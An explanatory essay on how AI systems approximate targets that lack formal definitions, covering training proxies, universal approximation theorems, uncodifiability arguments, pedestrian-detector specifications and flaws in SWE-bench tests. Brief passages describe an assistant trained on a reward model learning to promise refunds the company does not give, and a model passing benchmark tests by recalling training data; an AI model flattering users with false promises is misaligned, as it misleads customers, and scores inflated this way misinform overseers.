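# Approximating an AI system's objective when the target has no closed-form description

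## The dispute and the terms it uses

In machine learning, developers give a program examples and adjust it until its outputs match them, instead of writing out the rules it should follow. The method has spread furthest in tasks whose rules nobody knows how to write down, such as translation, driving and answering complaints. Developers of such a system have a *target*, which is what the system should do or maximise, but they have no formula for it. The finished system can at best approximate the target, meaning come close to it. Mathematicians have exact ways of stating how close an approximation is. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether "approximation" still has a definite meaning when nobody can state what the system is approximating.

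### The dispute in three steps

All sides agree that many tasks, such as producing a good translation or a tactful letter, have no *formal specification*, a statement of the target precise enough for a machine to check whether an output meets it. Narrow tasks do have one. A program that sorts a list of names succeeds if its output contains the same names in alphabetical order, which a few lines of code can check. Researchers who want mathematical guarantees about AI systems need something similar for behaviour in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) calls for a "safety specification", a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.

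One side replies that nobody needs a closed-form description. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which training changes little by little to move the outputs towards the right ones. The universal approximation theorems prove that for every continuous function on a closed and bounded region, some network comes as close to it as desired. *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, a chapter of the online textbook Neural Networks and Deep Learning, argues that almost any process amounts to computing a function, even describing the plot of a film and judging the acting, and that networks come with powerful algorithms for learning functions. On this view, a developer who can collect enough good translations never has to define a good translation. The chapter also cautions that the existence of a network that translates Chinese does not give anyone a way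 to build or recognise it. Hutter's *Universality of Neural Networks* likewise treats the ability to approximate a function as only a precondition for learning it.

The other side answers that this reply assumes there is a function to learn, as every theorem about approximating a function does. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make this objection most forcefully, because they hold that human behaviour supplies no stable function of the required kind. If there is no fact about which replies are good, or if that fact keeps changing, a larger network does not help.

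### An assistant that must give good replies

Suppose a company that sells kitchen goods by post sets up an AI assistant to answer its customers, and the managers want "good" replies. A customer writes that a kettle she bought as a present for Saturday arrived cracked. The managers would recognise a good reply. It would get the returns policy right, address the Saturday deadline and promise only what the warehouse can deliver. Good replies in this sense are the target, but no manager could turn that target into a test that a machine could run on every possible reply.

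Training, however, requires an explicit quantity to optimise, called the *training objective*. The company might train the network to predict 50,000 old staff replies word by word, in which case the objective measures how badly the network predicts the next word. Or it might pay people to compare pairs of replies, train a second network (a *reward model*) to score replies as those people would, and then train the assistant to get high scores. Either way, the company has replaced the target with a *proxy*, a quantity it can measure. Both proxies have foreseeable faults. Staff sometimes gave wrong answers, and the people comparing replies may prefer a warm reply that promises a refund the company does not give.

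The assistant's behaviour is what it writes when the message about the kettle arrives. This can differ from what the objective favours, because training seldom brings the objective to its best possible value and the message may be unlike any of the training examples.

Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini drew this division in the first post of a safety blog by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory (announced in Vika, 2018, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*). According to Analytics India Magazine, they call the parts the "ideal" specification (the wishes), the "design" specification (the blueprint) and the "revealed" specification (the behaviour). Schlangen (2024), in *LLMs as Function Approximators*, makes a similar distinction for large language models, the networks behind chatbots. He separates the function that a person intends from the one that the model computes in response to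 the instructions. He treats a chatbot's standing instructions as part of the description of a function he calls "reply appropriately to the context".

The division matters because a bigger or better-trained network can narrow only the gap between behaviour and the training objective. It does not by itself narrow the gap between that objective and what the managers wanted, and a theorem about what networks can represent does not address that gap either.

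### Functions, errors and the cases that count

A function assigns exactly one output to each input. For example, the postage for a parcel is a function of its weight. A function doesn't need a formula, and a printed table of charges can define one just as an equation can. Inputs and outputs can also be text, because a computer stores letters as numbers.

Functions are therefore easy to define. If one manager reads a thousand replies and marks each "good" or "bad", her list is already a function on those replies. Since a function doesn't need a formula, the sceptic has to argue that nobody has settled the outputs for the inputs that matter, that different people settle them differently, or that the answers later change.

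A customer's message has many good answers, which complicates the choice of target function. Neural Networks and Deep Learning describes a translator as computing one of many functions, since a text usually has several acceptable translations. Schlangen notes that summarising is better modelled as a mapping from a text to a set of summaries, or to a "fuzzy" set, to which each summary belongs to some degree. Similarly, the assistant's function can take a message and a proposed reply and return a score between 0 and 1.

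Here f is the target function and g is the function that the network computes. The error on an input x is |f(x) − g(x)|. If the manager would score a reply at 0.9 and the network scores it at 0.7, the error is 0.2. There are two common ways to combine many such errors into one figure. The worst-case error is the largest error on any input. The approximation theorem limits this error, keeping g within the chosen tolerance of f for every input in the region. Developers who train and test networks usually work with the average error, which depends on how often each kind of case occurs.

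The *data distribution* is the set of probabilities with which inputs and correct outputs occur. Suppose managers at a company would reject 2% of its assistant's replies to questions about delivery and 30% of its replies in refund disputes. In the spring, when the company tests the assistant, 90% of messages concern delivery and the rest are refund disputes, so managers would reject 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8% of replies overall. After Christmas, half the messages are refund disputes, and the rate rises to 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%, although the assistant has not changed. A difference between the distribution in training or testing and the one in use is called a *distribution shift*.

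With these terms it is possible to say when an approximation is meaningful, that is, when the claim "this system comes close to its target" has a content that someone could find to be false. It takes four conditions:

- The target is settled on a stated range of cases. For "questions about delivery times" the managers can say which replies are good. For "anything a customer might write" they probably cannot.
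- There is an error measure, such as the share of replies that a manager would reject. Schlangen points out that the right measure varies with the type of task.
- There are cases to check against, with answers that do not come from the system under test.
- The error is small where the system acts. A low error on the spring messages is no help in January.

A system may satisfy all of these on one range of cases and fail on another, so whether a network can approximate good replies depends on the range of cases.

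### What "no closed form" can mean

Much of the argument about targets with no closed-form description depends on what "closed form" means. A closed form is a finite expression built from an agreed list of standard functions and operations, but people disagree about what belongs on the list. Borwein and Crandall (2010), in *Closed Forms*, collect half a dozen definitions and call the notion "community-varying and epoch-dependent". For example, the equation x + eˣ = 0 has one real solution, about −0.567. Chow, in *What is a closed-form number?*, allows only arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms, and conjectures that this solution has no closed form. Borwein and Crandall would also allow the Lambert W function, which makes the solution −W(1), and they consider W(1) a splendid closed form. Under either definition, the solution can be computed to any number of digits.

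Applied to the target of an AI system, the phrase can cover five different situations.

| What "no closed form" means | Example | Obstacle to approximation |
|---|---|---|
| No elementary formula, but a program can compute it | The error function | None in principle |
| An exact definition, but no program computes it | Whether an arbitrary program halts | No general way to know how far off an answer is |
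| Known only through examples or judgements | Whether a photograph shows a cat | Error is measurable only on cases that someone has judged |
| Disputed or vague | Whether a reply is too blunt | Someone must choose whose verdict counts, or allow degrees |
| Changing over time | Whether a reply states the current returns policy | Old cases stop being evidence |

The error function, written erf, comes from the theory of measurement. When measurements follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), erf(1) is the probability that one of them falls within about 1.41 standard deviations of the mean, where the standard deviation is the usual measure of spread. It equals the area under the curve e^(−t²) between 0 and 1, multiplied by 2/√π. No finite combination of elementary functions, which are roughly those on a school calculator, gives the area from 0 to x for every x. Particular values of the function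 could still have an elementary formula, as Chow observes of such cases.

None of this hinders anyone who wants the number. The page Special Functions Wiki's *Taylor series for error function* gives an endless sum, whose first terms are

erf(z) = (2/√π) × (z − z³/3 + z⁵/10 − z⁷/42 + z⁹/216 − …).

At z = 1 every power of z equals 1, and the arithmetic is short. The true value is 0.8427 to four places.

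| Terms used | Last term inside the bracket | Running total | Distance from the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.128 | 0.286 |
| 2 | −1/3 | 0.752 | 0.090 |
| 3 | +1/10 | 0.865 | 0.022 |
| 4 | −1/42 | 0.838 | 0.004 |
| 5 | +1/216 | 0.843 | 0.001 |

The totals alternate above and below the true value, and the terms keep shrinking, so the error at any stage is smaller than the first term left out. After five terms, the error is less than about 0.0009. Someone who doesn't know the true value can therefore still tell how large the error might be, and can stop adding terms once that limit is small enough.

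Some programs halt, while others, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number without end, run forever. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program halts on a given input. The question has an exact meaning and always has a correct answer, yes or no, but Alan Turing proved in a paper published in 1937 that no program can answer it correctly in every case.

A common form of the proof assumes that such a program, H, exists. We can then write another program, D, which reads the text of any program P and uses H to predict whether P halts when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H predicts that P will halt, and stops if H predicts that P will run forever. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D, which contradicts the assumption.

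The halting problem remains unsolvable even if an approximate answer is acceptable. If 1 stands for "halts" and 0 for "runs forever", an output always within 0.4 of the correct value could be rounded to give the exact answer. A procedure can still converge on the right answer for every program, much as the series does for erf(1): it runs the program and guesses "runs forever" until the program stops, then switches to "halts". For each program, the guess is right from some moment on. But no program can compute, for every case, how long that will take, so there is no general way to tell a settled guess from a premature one. The procedure therefore lacks the error bound that the series has at every step.

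How often a method is right depends on how one counts the inputs. *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (2015) measures the share of errors among all inputs up to a given length, which is an average error in the sense above. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (2013) reports results of the computer scientist Nancy Lynch on programs that test for halting and may answer "I don't know". Under one numbering of all programs, the share on which any such tester fails approaches 100% as one goes down the list, while under another there is a tester whose share of failures approaches zero. In one C++-like language, a tester can reach any failure rate above zero because programs that obviously halt far outnumber the rest. The paper notes that this result gives no information about how hard the interesting programs are. Similarly, when a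 company reports a low average error for its assistant, the figure may mostly reflect easy cases.

A target can therefore be approximated without a closed form, but an exact definition doesn't guarantee that it can be. Neither example settles the case of the kitchen company, which has no exact definition of its target, only its managers' judgements. Where the managers agree, as they may about delivery times, their judgements define a target, and the company can measure the network's error against a sample of them. But two managers may disagree about whether to apologise to a customer who broke the kettle herself. The company can then follow one of them, average the two or treat correctness as a matter of degree, and each choice gives the network a different function to learn. The returns policy may also change, so that a reply that was correct in July is wrong in August. Retraining can deal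 with that if somebody notices that the July examples no longer apply.

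## Why many tasks have no formal specification

The managers of the kitchen company can recognise a good reply, but they cannot write a test for one. Philosophers described this problem decades before chatbots existed, and they disagreed about its cause. People may be following a rule that nobody has yet put into words, the rule may be too long to write down, or there may be no rule. The difference matters to a developer who wants to use examples in place of a definition. Examples can convey an unstated rule, but if good replies have nothing in common, past ones are no guide to the next.

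### Concepts that people use without defining them

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein looked for something that all games share and found nothing. Many games have a winner, but a child throwing a ball at a wall and catching it has nobody to beat. Chess and tennis take different skills, and ring-a-ring-a-roses takes hardly any. Wittgenstein compared games to members of a family, who resemble one another in build or in the way they walk, though no single trait has to appear in all of them. People still learn the word "game", and they explain it by describing a few games and saying that these and similar things are games.

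In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits later defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could walk to the hole and drop the ball in, but accepts a rule against it. Philosophers still dispute whether this definition covers every game. Even if it does, it would not help a machine much, because the machine would have to detect which obstacles are unnecessary and which players accept them freely. So the lack of a definition does not prove that none is possible, but a definition in words may still fall well short of a formal specification.

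Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, made a related point about skills in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "We can know more than we can tell." He gave the example that people can pick out a face among thousands without being able to say how. Police forces had partly solved this problem by having witnesses assemble a likeness from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. Polanyi answered that the witness must still match the nose she remembers to one of the pictures, and she cannot say how she does that either.

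People may be unable to state the rule they follow even when it is very simple. Polanyi's *Personal Knowledge* (1958) gives the rule a cyclist follows to stay upright. For a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the curve she steers must be inversely proportional to the square of her speed, so if she doubles her speed, the curve should be a quarter as sharp. Almost no cyclist knows this rule, and knowing it does not teach anyone to ride.

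For other abilities the rule may be enormous. The mathematician John von Neumann considered this possibility in his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He started from Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's theorem about networks of idealised nerve cells, which either fire or stay silent. A cell with two inputs computes "and" if it needs both signals to fire, and "or" if it needs only one. An input that blocks the cell supplies "not". McCulloch and Pitts showed that a finite network of such cells can produce any behaviour that can be described completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words.

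Von Neumann then asked whether people can describe every behaviour in that way. Describing how to recognise a triangle with straight sides is easy. But people also recognise triangles with curved sides, with gaps in their sides, or with no outline, only shading where the inside would be. The description grows with each addition, and its boundaries stay uncertain. Triangles are also only a tiny part of what people see as similar. Von Neumann conjectured that the simplest definition of visual resemblance might be the pattern of connections in the part of the brain that sees.

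If he was right, an exact description of the task exists, but nobody could use it to check a machine without first copying out a large part of a brain. A trained network can't supply a substitute, because its millions of adjustable numbers describe exactly which pictures it will accept as triangles, rather than which ones it should accept. A network checked against its own numbers would always pass, even when it was wrong.

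Ethics raises a further difficulty, because even a very long list of moral rules may go wrong. In *Virtue and Reason*, the philosopher John McDowell (1979) used the example of kindness. A kind person notices what a situation calls for. That isn't always sparing people's feelings, since sometimes somebody's rights matter more, and a kind person must be able to tell when. McDowell argued that nobody could reduce this ability to a code. However subtle the code, applying it mechanically would sometimes strike its own author as wrong. He took the idea from Aristotle, who held that generalisations about conduct are true only for the most part.

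Suppose the kitchen company writes a rule that the assistant must offer a replacement for any kettle that arrives broken. A customer then writes that her broken kettle was a present for her mother, who has since died. The managers would not want the assistant to offer her a new kettle, so they add an exception for bereavement. The next customer also mentions a death, but she needs the replacement by Friday for forty guests at the funeral. The managers can add an exception to the exception, but McDowell claims that they will never finish adding exceptions.

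Consistent behaviour doesn't prove that a person is following a particular rule, even one she can't state. McDowell called the assumption that she must be following one a prejudice, and used an example of Wittgenstein's against it. A pupil learns to "add 2" and correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000. Then he continues with 1004 and 1008, and doesn't think he has changed anything. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fitted the teacher's rule, but it fitted other rules as well. The same is true of any finite stretch of correct behaviour, so it leaves open what comes next.

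Philosophers now call McDowell's view the uncodifiability thesis. According to *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, it means that nobody can "finitely or reasonably" list the exceptions to moral principles. A list too long for anyone to reasonably write might still be finite, as von Neumann's description of visual resemblance would be, and a large enough network might in effect contain it. An infinite list would be a more serious obstacle. McDowell's examples make it very plausible that no one could reasonably write the list, but they do not establish that it is infinite, because a long finite list would also produce one exception after another.

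### Whether there must be a pattern to learn

The most direct reply to McDowell starts from the fact that people learn these concepts. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, observe that people change their moral verdicts as they learn descriptive facts. Someone hears that an action broke a promise and judges it wrong. She changes her mind when she hears that breaking the promise saved a life, then returns to her first verdict when she learns that many more people died as a result.

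They argue against McDowell's side from how children learn moral words. A child learns "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of cases, then applies the words to new actions, and other people mostly accept how she uses them. If the cases she learned from had no descriptive feature or combination of features in common, they would have given her no guidance about new ones, and her success would be luck. Since it plainly isn't luck, they conclude that right actions must share a pattern that can be described in plain facts, however complicated it is and whether or not anyone has put it into words.

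This argument is directed against what Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, calls the "shapeless" thesis, the view that the actions to which a moral word correctly applies have nothing in common in natural, non-moral terms. According to Tsu, Jackson and his co-authors object that the thesis conflicts with the platitude that whether a word applies to something depends on what that thing is like. The argument would work equally well for terms outside ethics, such as "game", "pedestrian" or "good reply".

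Particularists are philosophers who doubt that morality consists of principles. *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (McDowell, 1981) offers them an explanation of how a child can learn from examples which actions are kind. On this account, kind actions have their kindness in common. A person who cares about other people's feelings can see this similarity and extend it to new cases, but an outsider who doesn't share that concern and has only a physical description of each action may not see it. The child succeeds because she already reacts to people much as her teachers do, and the examples merely direct those reactions.

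Jonathan Dancy, another particularist, also accepts that people acquire a general competence from particular cases. *Particularism, Perception and Judgement* (Smith 2006) reports that Dancy gives principles a modest part in this, as reminders of the sort of importance a property can have. "Keep your promises" reminds a person to look out for promises but leaves her to judge how much a particular promise matters. Tsu offers a limited defence of particularism against the argument from patterns. Some particularists have pointed to artificial neural networks as a model of how a mind could learn to sort new cases without storing any rules.

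A network that sorts new cases correctly must be responding to something in its inputs, so it is hard to use networks to support the claim that there is no pattern. Much of the dispute is about what counts as a pattern. If a bare list of cases with their verdicts counts, then every finite set of cases has a pattern, and the claim that one exists is trivial. Jackson, Pettit and Smith need a pattern that carries over to new cases. McDowell can grant them that and still deny that anyone could describe it without using words such as "kind".

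Almost certainly, nobody has stated a rule for "game" or "kind" that a machine could check. It is plausible that no usable rule of this sort exists, and von Neumann and McDowell give reasons to expect this. But nothing they wrote implies that there is no regularity at all in how people use these words, and the ease with which people learn them is evidence against this.

Developers can train a network on examples of a regularity that nobody can state, so the first two claims do not rule this out. But if McDowell is right that it takes human concerns to see what unites the good replies, a network without those concerns might match every training example and then go on differently, like the pupil after 1000. Philosophy cannot determine how often this happens, so somebody has to test the network on new cases.

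The reply from patterns also depends on people agreeing about new cases, since that agreement is what it tries to explain. On some tasks, people don't agree. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described an extreme kind in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), which called the problems of public policy "wicked". A chess player who wants checkmate in five moves knows exactly when she has succeeded, but planners who want to reduce poverty first have to decide what poverty is. If they define it as low income, the problem may lie in the economy or in people's skills. If it lies in skills, schools are part of the problem, and health may be too. Each way of stating the problem suggests a remedy, so the planners cannot finish defining the problem before they consider solutions.

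Rittel and Webber listed ten features of wicked problems, and several bear on learning from examples. Solutions can be judged better or worse, but not true or false. No test can show conclusively how good a solution is, because a policy's consequences continue for years. Every attempt changes the situation, so planners cannot try an alternative under the same conditions. Each problem is also essentially unique. If that is literally true, old cases teach little about new ones. But it is probably an exaggeration even for public policy, where governments do learn something from one another, and Rittel and Webber supported it with examples rather than measurements. The kitchen company's assistant has a much tamer task as long as it answers questions about deliveries. An instruction to "keep our customers loyal" would make its task more like the planners'.

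### Writing requirements for a pedestrian detector

Standards for safety-critical products tell engineers to write down what a component must do. ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, has developers list the hazards, set safety goals, and refine those goals step by step into requirements for each piece of software. They then check the software against the requirements. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that this procedure assumes a complete specification of each component's behaviour, which a component trained on examples does not have.

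*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) compares the requirements "detect obstacles within 10 meters" and "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters". Engineers can state the first precisely and meet it by ordinary programming, with radar and laser sensors that register anything solid. They cannot do the same for the second, because nobody can list necessary and sufficient conditions for being a pedestrian. "Pedestrian" is a human category, like Wittgenstein's example of games, and people grasp it partly through examples.

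ISO 26262 recommends dozens of methods for checking software, but developers can't use many of them without a specification. Salay and Czarnecki calculated the share still usable in two situations, giving more weight to methods the standard recommends more strongly. Without a specification, but with code that people can understand, developers could still use 50% of the methods for verifying a design and 52% of those for testing. With a specification but an implementation that nobody can interpret, they could use 97% of the testing methods but only 26% of the verification methods. A neural network that detects pedestrians has neither a specification nor an implementation that people can interpret.

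Salay and Czarnecki's first recommendation is that engineers should program, not train, any requirement they can specify completely. When they can't specify a requirement, they can sometimes replace it with a stricter one that they can. For example, a car that brakes for every obstacle also brakes for every pedestrian, so it doesn't need to distinguish pedestrians from other obstacles. This doesn't work when a collision is unavoidable and the car has to choose what to hit.

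For the rest, they propose *partial* specifications, which are formal statements that every correct answer must satisfy but that do not determine the answer. They define a complete specification as one that allows exactly one output for each permitted input, and a partial specification as one that allows at least one and possibly several. Their complete specification is stricter than a formal specification in the sense used so far, which may accept several outputs. Their report contains several kinds of partial specification.

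| Kind of statement | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient condition | A standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is a pedestrian | People in wheelchairs, or half hidden behind a van |
| Necessary condition | A pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall | Most things under 8 feet are not pedestrians |
| Invariant | Moving the contents of the picture one pixel to the right does not change the answer | Whether the answer was right to begin with |
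| Probabilistic constraint | The heights of pedestrians follow a known distribution | Any single case |
| Constraint from context | A pedestrian is near the road and not in a shop window | Which of the figures near the road are people |

Such statements are useful because each covers an unlimited number of pictures, while any training set is finite. Developers can use them to generate new examples, steer training, check the finished network, or raise an alarm if the network reports a 12-foot-tall pedestrian while the car is on the road. In one design, when the network's confidence is low, a simple programmed rule takes over and treats anything under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian.

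But the statements have exceptions, as McDowell would predict. A shop-window mannequin has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, but it is not a pedestrian. A tall father with a child on his shoulders may exceed the limit of 8 feet, which Salay and colleagues had put at 9 in the earlier paper. Salay and Czarnecki therefore say that their conditions hold "with high likelihood". Even the invariant needs a qualification. It requires F(g(I)) = F(I) for every picture I, where F is the detector and g moves the contents one pixel to the right. Applied 1,920 times, it requires the same answer even though the pedestrian has left a picture 1,920 pixels wide.

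Salay and Czarnecki also describe what they call the grounding problem. The sufficient condition defines pedestrians in terms of legs, arms and heads, but the camera records only the brightness and colour of pixels. To apply the condition, a program needs definitions of "leg" and "head", which are as hard to write as a definition of "pedestrian". Polanyi's witness has the same problem when she chooses from her box of noses.

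Because partial specifications leave much open, Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers also specify in advance what the training and test examples must contain, and then verify that the collected data comply. The examples should cover the whole range of situations in which the component will work, with more examples of situations where a mistake would be more dangerous. For the kitchen company, this might mean requiring at least a third of the test messages to concern refunds, although only a tenth of the messages it receives do.

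Standards bodies have since taken a similar approach. In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles that defines a separate life cycle for data sets, from requirements through verification to maintenance. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency used its 2024 guidance on machine learning to ask applicants to define the conditions in which a system will operate and show that their data are complete and representative for those conditions.

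This replaces one kind of specification with another, a requirement on the data. The requirement can specify which situations the examples must include, such as children at dusk or cyclists on foot, but the correct answer in each situation still comes from the people who label the pictures. A data requirement therefore helps most where those people agree, as they usually do about pedestrians.

### When a formal test misses the intent

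One program can run another and check the result, so the lack of a formal specification seems as if it should not matter in programming. Developers of AI models have relied on such checks in SWE-bench, a collection of problems from real software projects. Each problem includes an "issue", a user's report of a fault or request for a change, and the code as it stood at the time. The model has to change the code, and hidden tests from the programmers' own solution determine whether it succeeded. Some tests check that the fault has gone, and others check that everything else still works.

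OpenAI commissioned a better version because the first had faults. Expert software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the problems, three to each, and kept 500. The result, SWE-bench Verified, appeared in August 2024 and became a standard measure of progress. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI later re-examined 138 of the 500 that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 82 of them (59.4%).

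In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. One issue was a request for a tool that draws diagrams of programs to take account of "type hints", notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The hidden tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the original programmers had chosen and the issue never mentioned, so a model that solved the problem using any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work beyond the problem description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had repaired three.

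The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests are a common reason for failure. If every problem outside the audit were sound, the share would be 82 out of 500, or about 16%. The selection also means the engineers mainly looked for tests that reject good solutions. Tests that accept bad solutions would show up among the problems that models pass.

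A model can still pass a test with hidden demands if the answer was in its training data. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. In such cases, a higher score reflects the model's training data rather than its ability to repair software.

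OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which had the same problem. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company withdrew its endorsement after a review found flaws in about 30% of the tasks. Each flaw is easy to repair once noticed, but the engineers had no way to list in advance every form a correct solution might take. The tests were precise enough for a machine to run, but they specified one team's solution, when the target was any change that fixes the fault.

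Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue more generally in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that no training objective can fully capture what developers intend, because human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave unusual cases unsettled. Narrow tasks such as sorting a list of names are exceptions. The claim is much more credible for the general-purpose assistants that Maier and colleagues have in mind, since expert reviewers could not make the tests match the intent even for repairs to computer programs.

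### Data in place of elegant theory

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, all then at Google, suggested that theories of language may never be elegant, and that researchers should stop trying to write the rules, accept the complexity and rely on large amounts of data. The title plays on an essay by the physicist Eugene Wigner about how well mathematics describes nature. Physics has short formulas such as f = ma, but sciences that deal with people have found nothing comparable. A grammar of English can run to more than 1,700 pages and still be incomplete.

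"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" draws its evidence from speech recognition and machine translation, the great successes of language technology at the time. Both are harder than, for example, sorting documents by topic. They succeeded because people already transcribe speech and translate texts every day for their own purposes, which produces millions of examples of inputs paired with the desired outputs. In 2006 Google had released counts of word sequences from a trillion words of web text, a million times the size of the Brown Corpus, the standard collection of the 1960s. The web text was full of mistakes, but its size more than made up for them. The paper reports that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less.

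Halevy and his co-authors made the original argument for using data when a target has no formal definition. Language allows infinitely many sentences, but people use a limited stock of words and combinations. For many tasks, they argued, a billion or so examples amount to a closed set that represents, or at least approximates, what researchers need, without any rules to generate it. They claimed only that past cases cover future ones closely enough, not that a formula exists.

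The argument is strongest for tasks like translation, where there is a vast record of examples and the people who produced them were trying to do what the machine should do. It is weaker where important cases are rare, as in driving, or where the examples show something other than the target behavior, as the kitchen company's old replies do.

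## What the universal approximation theorems prove

Examples can replace rules only if a network can compute the function the examples come from. The universal approximation theorems, which several researchers proved around 1989, guarantee a close approximation under conditions that popular accounts often omit.

### The statement

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered networks with one hidden layer, a single row of simple units between the input and the output. The input x is a list of n numbers, each between 0 and 1, and the set of all such lists is the unit cube. The network computes

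G(x) = α₁σ(y₁·x + θ₁) + α₂σ(y₂·x + θ₂) + … + α_N σ(y_N·x + θ_N).

Here N is the number of units. The first unit multiplies each input number by a weight from its list y₁, adds up the products (y₁·x) and adds a constant θ₁. It then applies the *activation function* σ, and the network multiplies the result by α₁. The other units work the same way, each with its own y, θ and α. Cybenko allowed σ to be any continuous function that approaches 1 for large positive values and 0 for large negative ones, such as σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

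The theorem is that for every continuous function f on the unit cube and every tolerance ε > 0, there exist a number N and values for all the weights and constants such that |G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in the cube.

The order of "for every" and "there exists" matters. The function and the tolerance come first, so the network may depend on both, and a stricter tolerance usually requires a larger network. A single network could meet every tolerance for f only if it equalled f exactly, which Cybenko says is too much to expect. For example, a network with a smooth σ is itself smooth, so it can't reproduce the sharp corner of |x − 0.5|, although some network comes within a millionth of the function. The inputs come last, so the tolerance limits the worst-case error.

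Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved a similar theorem for any closed and bounded region and allowed σ to be discontinuous. They also proved a weaker version for every Borel measurable f, a class that includes discontinuous functions and virtually all functions of practical interest. In this version, for any probability distribution over inputs, some network stays within ε of f except on inputs whose total probability is less than ε.

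Suppose a kitchen company pays £4 to post a parcel of up to 2 kg and £7 for anything heavier. The output of a network with a continuous activation σ can't jump, but it can rise from £4 to £7 between 2 kg and 2.01 kg and be almost exactly right everywhere else. Sutherland's university lecture notes, *Universal Approximation* (2025), use a ramp like this to show that the average error can approach zero under any data distribution. But in this version of the theorem, the distribution is fixed before the network is chosen. If the company starts selling a pan that weighs 2.005 kg when packed, the same ramp gives the wrong postage for every one of those pans.

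Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) showed in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* that most earlier conditions on σ were special cases of a more general one. For continuous σ, the theorem holds exactly when σ is not a polynomial. If σ(t) = t², for example, every such network with one input computes a quadratic, however many units it has, and a quadratic cannot closely approximate a curve with two peaks. The general condition matters in practice because many modern networks use max(0, t), which grows without limit and so falls outside Cybenko's condition.

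### Building a function out of bumps

Cybenko assumes that there is a continuous function that neural networks can't approximate and derives a contradiction, so his proof doesn't construct a network. *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* gives a more visual argument.

A single unit with one input can act almost like a switch. With a weight of 1,000 and a constant of −300, it computes σ(1000x − 300). At x = 0.29 this is σ(−10), or about 0.00005, and at x = 0.31 it is σ(10), or about 0.99995. The output therefore rises from almost 0 to almost 1 near x = 0.3, and changing the constant moves the step.

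A network can combine two steps into a bump. If one unit steps up at 0.2 and another at 0.4, adding h times the first and subtracting h times the second gives about h between 0.2 and 0.4 and about 0 elsewhere. Five such pairs divide the range from 0 to 1 into five cells, and the designer can choose the height of the bump in each.

To approximate f(x) = x², the designer sets each height to the value of f at the centre of the cell, which gives 0.01, 0.09, 0.25, 0.49 and 0.81. The largest error is 0.19, at x = 1. With fifty cells, it falls to about 0.02. The method also works for other continuous functions, because within a small enough cell they stay close to their value at the centre.

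The steps aren't perfectly sharp, so the output is unreliable in a narrow window around each edge. The chapter fixes this by adding up many overlapping approximations, each to a small fraction of f, with their edges in slightly different places. An input then falls into the window of at most one approximation, and that approximation contributes little to the total.

With two inputs, a bump in the first makes a long ridge, and a bump in the second makes another ridge at right angles to it. If both have height h, their sum is 2h where they cross and at most h elsewhere. In a second hidden layer, a unit that switches on at 1.5h leaves only a tower over the small square where the ridges cross. The network then adds up many towers of different heights. The same method works for any number of inputs, though it uses one more hidden layer than Cybenko's theorem needs.

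### How the cost grows with the number of inputs

We can calculate the number of cells needed when f changes slowly. Suppose that f changes by at most d whenever no coordinate changes by more than d. In a cell 0.2 wide, every point is within 0.1 of the centre in each coordinate, so the central value is wrong by at most 0.1. With one input, five cells are enough for this accuracy. (Sutherland's proof uses the value at the left end of each cell, so it needs ten.) With ten inputs, each side of the cube still needs five divisions, which makes 5¹⁰ cells.

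| Number of inputs | Cells for an error of 0.1 | Cells for an error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 25 | 100 |
| 3 | 125 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 10,000,000,000 |
| 784 (a picture of 28 × 28 pixels) | about 10⁵⁴⁸ | 10⁷⁸⁴ |

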